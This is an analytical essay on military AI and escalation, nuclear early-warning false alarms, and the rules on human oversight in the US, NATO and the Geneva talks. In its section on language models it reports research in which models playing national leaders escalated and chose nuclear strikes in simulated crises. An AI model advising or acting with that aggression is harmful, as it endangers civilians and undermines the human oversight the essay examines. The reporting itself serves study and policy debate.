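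In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military action. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation.

That conclusion goes too far. With only 29 players, the game could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested what people do when they know more or less about a rival's AI, in rounds slow enough for discussion, and not what happens when two automated forces fire at each other. The discussions may be more informative than the statistics. Players who didn't know the rival's capabilities wanted more diplomatic contact, and players in both groups worried that the rival's automated systems might misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack.

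Another RAND project, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), compared remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in small land battles. Opponents could exploit the remotely operated vehicles much more easily. The experiment wasn't about escalation, but a commander who has lost a few battles for this reason will probably want to take the human operator out of the loop.

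### Could machines make crises safer?

Losing a machine is easier to accept than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew. Wong likewise recalls that the first human deaths in RAND's game "really raised the temperature".

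But the same fact can make leaders more willing to attack. The Sasakawa account attributes part of the escalation in the game to the players' readiness to destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft. China may have thought such attacks carried little risk, yet they provoked the response that killed a submarine crew. So uncrewed forces probably make the early steps of a crisis more frequent and less dangerous. Whether that is safer overall depends on whether the two sides agree on how much a machine is worth, and the two sides in the game disagreed.

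Better sensors and analysis could also prevent misunderstandings. CSIS argues that writers on inadvertent escalation often ignore this benefit. It adds that wars are rare, so software that has learned from past events should normally treat an extra patrol as routine. That is plausible for software that advises a government over several days. But a patrol boat's software must decide within seconds whether an approaching object is a threat, and its designers may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one real attack.

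More data also helps with only some of the four pieces of information. A good camera might have shown East's operator that the West boat's rudder had jammed, and a shared display could show what friendly units are doing. But no sensor could have detected the private decision West's cabinet made about its radar.

People have escalated many crises without AI. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the Maddox and another destroyer spent hours defending themselves against a second attack that historians now know never happened. The United States responded by bombing North Vietnamese naval bases, and Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in Vietnam.

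Tonkin is strong evidence that human judgement and a few extra hours are not enough. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is sceptical of claims that military AI will transform deterrence, and the record of human error gives some support to that scepticism. Losing time can still be harmful, though. In 1964 someone could have used the hours before the bombing to check the reports more carefully, whereas in the strait there were only 50 seconds.

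### Limits, pauses, markings and hotlines

Some remedies don't need the other side's agreement. East could forbid its boats to fire at anything on land without approval from a headquarters that studies West's thresholds. In the example, the fight would then have stopped at sea. East might have lost two more boats, but they had no crews. The rule works only if the headquarters has information about West's thresholds. RAND's 2008 study urges the Air Force to make the enemy's thresholds a priority for intelligence before and during a campaign.

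An automatic pause would need every side's agreement, and *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty to build a circuit breaker into each side's military AI. The circuit breaker would track a score combining growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the score rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would suspend or reduce offensive action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that an aggressor might achieve its aims while keeping the score just below the trigger, and suggests including subtler forms of aggression in the score.

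A harder problem is that a navy that pauses must trust the enemy's boats to pause too. Altmann and Sauer point out that a state could change its software back within minutes of an inspection. They considered an agreement to keep swarms apart or put certain targets off limits, but doubted that states with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability. They prefer a ban on autonomous weapons.

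Navies could also mark automated vessels with a distinctive light or radio signal. An adversary would then know that a boat had no crew, and might react more patiently to its odd manoeuvres. But a marking can't show whether a person ordered a particular shot, since many boats can switch between automated and human control. It might also encourage attacks on marked boats, because an attacker would expect to kill no one. A navy could also put a false marking on a boat that did carry people.

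A hotline would have been useless during the 50 seconds of fighting, but it could have helped just afterwards, while West's cabinet was deciding whether to bomb the ports. East's government could have explained that its boats had fired automatically and that it had called them back. West would have had to decide whether to believe this, and might have been angry that a machine had been free to attack its coast. Altmann and Sauer propose that every such weapon carry a "glass box", a secure record of the data that pass between the weapon and its operators. They want it mainly for checking compliance with a treaty, but it could also have supported East's explanation, if East had been willing to reveal how its boats work.

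*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It would give militaries a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. Before the steering jammed, East and West might have used such a forum to discuss how their boats respond to warning shots. Horowitz thinks even the United States and China share an interest in such measures, because neither wants a war by mistake.

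Steps that prevent one kind of escalation can encourage another. RAND warns that reassuring an adversary may make a state look reluctant to fight and so invite deliberate escalation. West could have prevented the war by announcing that an attack on its coastal radar would mean war. But East would also have learned from the announcement which radar to destroy first if it ever planned an invasion.

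## Nuclear warning and machine advice in a crisis

In a nuclear crisis, leaders may have to decide how to respond to an attack before anything has exploded. A long-range missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and at first the only evidence comes from satellites and radars. If those sensors are wrong, a government could start a nuclear war while believing it was defending itself.

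### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when an alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Reports of four more launches followed. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight was the cause. The satellite on watch, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were in line, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into sensors built to detect a missile's hot exhaust.

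Petrov decided that the alarm was false. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later, according to the Arms Control Association. A real first strike would have used a barrage to cripple the Soviet Union before it could retaliate. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the new satellite system, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. He was well placed to judge the satellite system, which had gone into service before it was fully ready. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning its programs.

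The radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for the first quarter of an hour, so the lack of radar detections was weak evidence against an attack at first and became good evidence only as the minutes passed.

The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his part. Several levels of command stood between him and any launch, and Soviet plans at the time relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But he didn't know how his superiors would react, and he correctly told them that the computer's warning was false.

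### One picture from every sensor

If an AI system merged the data from all the satellites and radars and showed an officer in Petrov's position only "missile attack, 97%", the officer could no longer object that five missiles are too few for a real attack. Adding the number of missiles to the screen would be easy, but the objection also depends on who the enemy is. An enemy with a small arsenal, or one that has threatened a single limited strike, might well launch five.

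The officer can still make the radar check only if the radar data can be seen separately. A well-designed program would weigh the absence of a radar detection correctly for each minute of the flight, but the officer couldn't tell whether it had done so. Petrov's distrust of the satellites would be the hardest check to preserve, because it depended on knowing which sensor had raised the alarm and what was wrong with it.

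Separate sensors are valuable because they rarely fail together. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce one false alarm a year, at random, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. The two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But if a program that merges their data produces a false alarm of its own once every ten years, that alarm will appear to the officer to have the support of every sensor.

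Something similar happened in the United States in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents. At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A Pentagon display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

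A 47-cent computer chip was inserting the number 2 at random into messages from NORAD, the command that collected the data from all the sensors. No sensor had detected an attack, and officers at the other command centres could see this in data that came directly from some of the satellites and radars, but they still gave a lot of weight to the faulty display. The incident lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

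So access to separate data doesn't guarantee that people will rely on them, especially when their checklists assume that an attack could come at any minute. The data were still essential because they allowed NORAD to say that nothing was coming. The 2023 reconstruction considers what would have happened if the display had shown a sophisticated AI program's assessment instead of strange numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the program had reached its conclusion.

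### Does faster warning give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process more data than people can, make fewer mistakes and leave leaders more of the 30 minutes to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise this case in *Out of the Loop* (2025), including the hope that AI would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the output may use up the time saved, particularly because deep learning is opaque and it takes time to find out why it raised an alarm.

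The reply is persuasive because nuclear attacks are rare. If a system raises one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years, about 99% of its alarms are false. No leader could responsibly act on such an alarm without checking it. Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the system on, so they must use simulations, which contain assumptions. Schwartz and Horowitz mention a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mainly data that fitted their beliefs about American aggression, and it contributed to a Soviet war scare in 1983.

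How much time AI could save depends on what evidence the leader waits for. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and any order to retaliate must go out by minute 25. If analysts need 8 minutes to assess the satellite data, the leader has 17 minutes to decide. If AI does the work in one minute, the leader has 24, but the extra 7 minutes all come before the best evidence, which is confirmation from ground radar. The radar can't detect the warhead until it rises above the horizon at about minute 15, so a leader who insists on that confirmation has about 10 minutes with or without AI.

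Staff could still use those minutes to bring the leader to a secure telephone, call the other government or examine pictures from a second satellite. The Soviet Union apparently added one after 1983, so that it could always see the American missile fields from two very different angles. A government can gain far more time by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, because then it doesn't have to decide before the missiles land.

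If a false alarm led to a launch, the legal question would be whether an honest mistake can justify using force in self-defence. Amoroso and colleagues say that scholars have hardly explored this idea, called "putative" self-defence, and have debated it mostly in connection with cyberattacks.

### Language models as advisers

Besides detecting an attack, AI could advise leaders on how to respond. Researchers have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, by having them play national leaders in imaginary crises.

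Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early test with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. These models are long out of date, and they acted without human oversight, which Rivera and colleagues distinguish from advising a person.

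A year later, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested ways to reduce escalation in a similar game, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and running each version ten times. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, reduced the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced the score by 57%, and nuclear actions, already rare, no longer occurred. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%.

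Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that simple changes can make a large difference. But they tested one model in one scenario, which began without a conflict, and they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered at once would have scored very well. The results also give reason for concern, because a model that becomes calmer after one added sentence may become more aggressive after another.

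In a newer set of 21 games, totalling 329 turns, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

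GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one. The opponent was not told that the change was unintended. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times, twice because an accident replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more severe one.

The rules help to explain these results, because the side that escalated more on a given turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Some scenarios included a warning to the attacker that the opportunity might not come again. Payne concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons is no obstacle to these models, but they may have escalated because that was how to win. He also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference.

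The models look more cautious when they answer single questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a state should do in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, although some recommended threatening to use them in more than 20%.

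Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. Differences in rules and scenarios probably account for much of the rest. A leader who consulted a model repeatedly during a long crisis would also have many chances to receive an extreme recommendation.

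### What such tests say about advice to a leader

For a leader, the most useful result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A president who asks only once cannot tell that the next answer might be different. This is a weakness in the advice whether or not the crisis is real. A simple precaution would be to ask several times and show the president all the answers.

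The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and good advice might reflect those differences.

Simulations are much weaker evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a game, and this affects how people play too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe human wargames in which some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. To show that models are more dangerous than people, researchers need to give both the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. They cite an earlier study of a US–China crisis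 in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that study did not include nuclear options.

Neither the three games nor the benchmark included a person who received the advice and then made the decision. A leader might dismiss a reckless recommendation, or might come to rely on the model and follow it with little thought, as Rivera and colleagues fear. A better experiment would put experienced officials in the same simulated crisis and randomly give them advice from a model, advice from a human, or no advice, with some of the advice deliberately bad. The officials would still know it was a game, but the experiment would at least test how people respond to the advice, which matters most for human oversight.

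### Why a state might remove the human

A government might take people out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. If carrying out a nuclear threat would bring devastating retaliation, an enemy may expect the leader to back down. An automatic launch wouldn't depend on the leader's willingness to follow through. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that driver can no longer swerve.

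The study tested the idea on two samples of the British public, about 1,860 people in total, and on 117 members of Parliament. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

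In the first public survey, people put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed defying the threat rose from 11% to 20%. The second survey used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

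The members of Parliament reacted differently. They put the chance of a launch at 39% in both versions but were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

This is modest evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat work better. It comes from conditions that favour the threat, because all respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, or that it had no hidden way to switch the system off. It would also face the risk of an accident, which the public, though not the politicians, thought was greater with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend such systems.

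Fear of losing the ability to retaliate could be another motive for automating nuclear launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see this as a precedent and think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, whatever assurances governments have given.

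### What the nuclear powers have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

| State | Main statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | The decision, and steps before and after it |
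| United Kingdom | June 2022: "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Control of the weapons; a joint statement with the US and France adds "informing" |
| France | August 2022, recalled in 2026: human control of actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The decision, and steps before and after it |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Nuclear weapons generally |
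| China | November 2024, with the US: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| India | February 2026: nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions; it also endorsed a 2024 international text that adds "informing" |

These promises are worth having. A fully automatic launch like the one in the Estonia scenario would break most of them. But the Soviet Perimeter system might comply with several, because an officer in the bunker still had to act. That officer would have had very little information beyond what the machine's sensors reported.

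China's and India's statements cover the decision but not the information behind it. A president could personally order a launch because of a false alarm from a program that nobody in the room understood, and the order would still comply with both statements.

The word "informing" in the American, British and French wording goes further, because it requires a person somewhere in the process that produces the warning. But it doesn't require that person to be able to check the warning. The officers who watched the faulty displays in 1980 would have met the requirement, since they were people informing the decision.

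According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice. In a separate 2026 statement, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

Governments could make a stronger promise that covers the warning itself. They could agree that no leader will receive an AI assessment of an attack without the separate readings from each type of sensor, and that no alarm will count as confirmed until two types of sensor agree. Other states would find this hard to verify, because warning systems are closely guarded secrets. But each government would have a reason to keep the promise, since a false alarm in its own system could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake.

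## What governments require of human oversight

Governments promise less human oversight of conventional weapons than of nuclear ones. Their rules for conventional weapons usually make someone responsible for an attack, and sometimes require that a person be able to stop it. The rules are much vaguer about what that person should know, and they barely address how long the person should have to decide.

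### The American standard

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government deliberately left the phrase open. A 2018 American paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every context. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a drone that searches for trucks near a village need different treatment. But the open wording makes it hard to show that any weapon falls short. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguity when it revised the directive that year.

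The judgement can come long before the strike. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Suppose a commander studies a map of farmland in the morning, concludes that any large vehicle there will be a rocket launcher, and sends a drone to destroy what it finds. At noon the drone hits a farmer's truck. The commander may have exercised the kind of judgement the directive requires, even though nobody looked at the truck.

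Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the text, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He blames the confusion on two meanings of the phrase. In one sense there is always a human in the loop, because somebody authorises the mission and sends the forces, as was true even of the catapult. That doesn't mean that anyone approves the individual target, which is the other sense.

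The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms. However, Horowitz found that many people inside the department thought such weapons were prohibited.

Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile used where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then finds a target, with nobody able to call off the attack. Horowitz counts two human judgements, the commander's and the operator's. He expects an autonomous tank to have much more tightly limited missions and more oversight, because it would meet a far greater variety of objects. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. That is a good rule, but the directive doesn't include it and leaves the matter to the officials who review each weapon.

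### What the directive says about information and time

The directive's requirements on information are more specific than its best-known phrase. The Department of Defense requires a display that trained operators can readily understand, gives clear feedback on the system's status, and distinguishes the operators' actions from the machine's. Data sources must be transparent to "relevant personnel". The armed services must also teach operators and commanders what the system can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

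These are mostly facts about the machine. An operator trained this way should know that the software confuses camouflage nets with launchers, one of the five things worth knowing before a strike. The directive doesn't require the screen to show who is in the farmhouse or how old the photograph is. It relies instead on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which its users must follow anyway.

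It requires that operators be able to stop a supervised weapon, which implies that they have some time to decide, but it sets no minimum. A ship's crew with 1.6 seconds per missile might satisfy the wording.

The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". If Maven counts as ordinary software, the rules on displays, testing and training do not apply to it, although its users may choose far more targets than any autonomous weapon does. The requirement that operators understand a system's limits would then not have covered the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike.

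For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve the design before formal development, and three must approve the weapon again before fielding. Some weapons, including supervised defences against incoming weapons, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of "urgent military need". In practice, then, "appropriate" means whatever these officials accept, and the directive doesn't require them to publish their reasons. It also permits exports, and Human Rights Watch points out that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country.

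### The revision that was due in September

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could provide that control, and perhaps so could someone who reviews the strikes the next morning. The memorandum says America's competitors use AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but doesn't define the phrase.

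The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had warned against a hurried rewrite. He argues that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could also try to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put reliability first. His argument is most convincing for mistakes that would kill the military's own soldiers. The military has less incentive to prevent mistakes that would kill civilians in enemy territory, and the directive's language on human judgement matters most in those cases.

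The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance staff follow when they choose and strike targets. The new version, approved in April 2026, gives AI a larger role, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which recounts a Bloomberg report based on internal documents. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that people initiate actions under the present rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes followed years of study.

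These accounts of the doctrine are second-hand and in other languages, so the exact meaning of "control" is uncertain. The human stays in the loop if "control" means that a person must still approve what the AI starts, but moves onto the loop if it means only monitoring. The doctrine reportedly describes a possible future and does not order the fielding of such systems.

### What Congress might add

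The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. Systems would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
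- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give the people in charge "adequate monitoring data"
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets

The military would also have to log failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

The records could be the most useful part of the draft, because after a strike like the one at Minab, investigators could see which database entry the software had used and whether anyone had opened it. But the records wouldn't help the operator before the strike, and a system can "allow" supervision while its operator is busy with something else. The draft also doesn't define "adequate" or set a minimum time for review.

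Unlike the directive, it would cover decision-support systems as well as weapons because, according to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement. But it doesn't define that judgement, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name might still be said to exercise it.

In its draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, that also aims to avoid slowing the military down. The draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against a capable enemy, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the testing requirement much less useful if it left few people to do the testing.

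Later in June, the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The two chambers can change or drop these provisions until they agree on a final text. Concern about speed continued at a hearing in Washington on September 16, where critics warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

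### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that companies selling it AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association.

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic went to court. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, but an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request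 for an emergency stay on April 8.

The government holds that the chain of command should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. The June memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. This is a serious argument, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that the supplier may switch off. But the directive allows fully autonomous weapons, so the safeguard in Anthropic's contract was stricter than government policy. A company may also know better than its customer where its model is unreliable.

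Even if Anthropic won, a contract would be a weak substitute for a public rule, because the Pentagon could buy a model from another company with fewer conditions. The safeguard also did not cover decision support. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped organise the 1,000 attacks on the first day of the Iran war. That did not require a fully autonomous weapon, and officers could approve every target without the time or records to check it.

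### British, NATO and Australian wording

America's allies have chosen similar words, which The Cove calls "siblings". British military guidance from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight". An earlier British policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

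NATO's phrase is nearly the same as one in the Pentagon's AI principles. It mainly covers who will answer for a decision, while the British wording also covers what people do when the system is in use. Both sets of principles call for AI that the relevant people can understand to an appropriate degree. Neither specifies how much an operator must know about a target or how long a review should last.

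A scenario in The Cove shows how this vagueness could affect an officer. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires AI to be lawful and its controls proportionate, but it doesn't specify which standard applies. The commander improvises a procedure, which happens to work.

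The Cove suggests procedures that units could try without waiting for new doctrine. The operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful, and what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds. Lawyers might also have to review a decision-support system again whenever its maker updates the underlying model.

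These proposals deal with information much more directly than the national policies do. But five questions in 30 seconds leave 6 seconds for each, so the proposals can work at that speed only if staff have prepared most of the answers before the recommendation arrives.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

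In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Campaigners count more than 120 states in favour of a treaty. According to The Cove, 42 states backed meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

Delegates have been working from draft texts, and a 2025 version called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. The change would matter because control depends partly on whether a person can limit or stop the weapon, while good faith depends on the person's honesty. An officer can honestly rely on a map that is ten years out of date. "Care" might cover the failure to check the map, but states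 would have to agree on how much care to require.

The ICRC's 2021 proposal is more concrete. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and scale of use, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. Users would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time. These rules would prohibit a drone from searching for launchers around an inhabited farmhouse, however good its software was, but would probably allow a ship's defensive gun to stay in service.

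American officials reply that the existing law of armed conflict does not require a fixed standard of human control, and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. Horowitz adds that the term "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many existing guided missiles receive, and that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications.

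Unreliable communications are a strong argument against requiring live supervision everywhere, but a much weaker one against limits on targets, area and duration, because a weapon can stay within those limits without a radio link. Existing law already requires attackers to take precautions, as those who argue from it point out, but governments disagree about how much doubt it permits. Citing that law therefore does not settle what an operator needs to know.

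Russia also holds that existing law is enough. It accepts that people should keep control of these weapons, but wants each state to choose the form of control and does not think the control has to be direct. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on the subject, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

China has supported a ban on very few autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that are lethal, run without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. China says that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. This puts a human on the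 loop but does not ensure that the person knows enough to decide when to suspend the weapon or has time to do so.

The table compares these texts. Only the American, British and NATO ones are policies in force.

| Text | Must a person be present? | Must the person have information? | Must the person have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No, if someone used judgement beforehand | Yes about the system, little about the target | No minimum |
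| Senate committee draft (June 2026) | The system must allow supervision and intervention | "Adequate" monitoring data | No minimum |
| British policy | Involvement, either live or through limits set beforehand | An "appropriate" understanding of the system | No minimum |
| NATO principles | No, but a person must be responsible | An "appropriate" understanding of the system | No minimum |
| China's test for acceptable weapons (2022) | Someone must be able to suspend the weapon | Not specified | No minimum |
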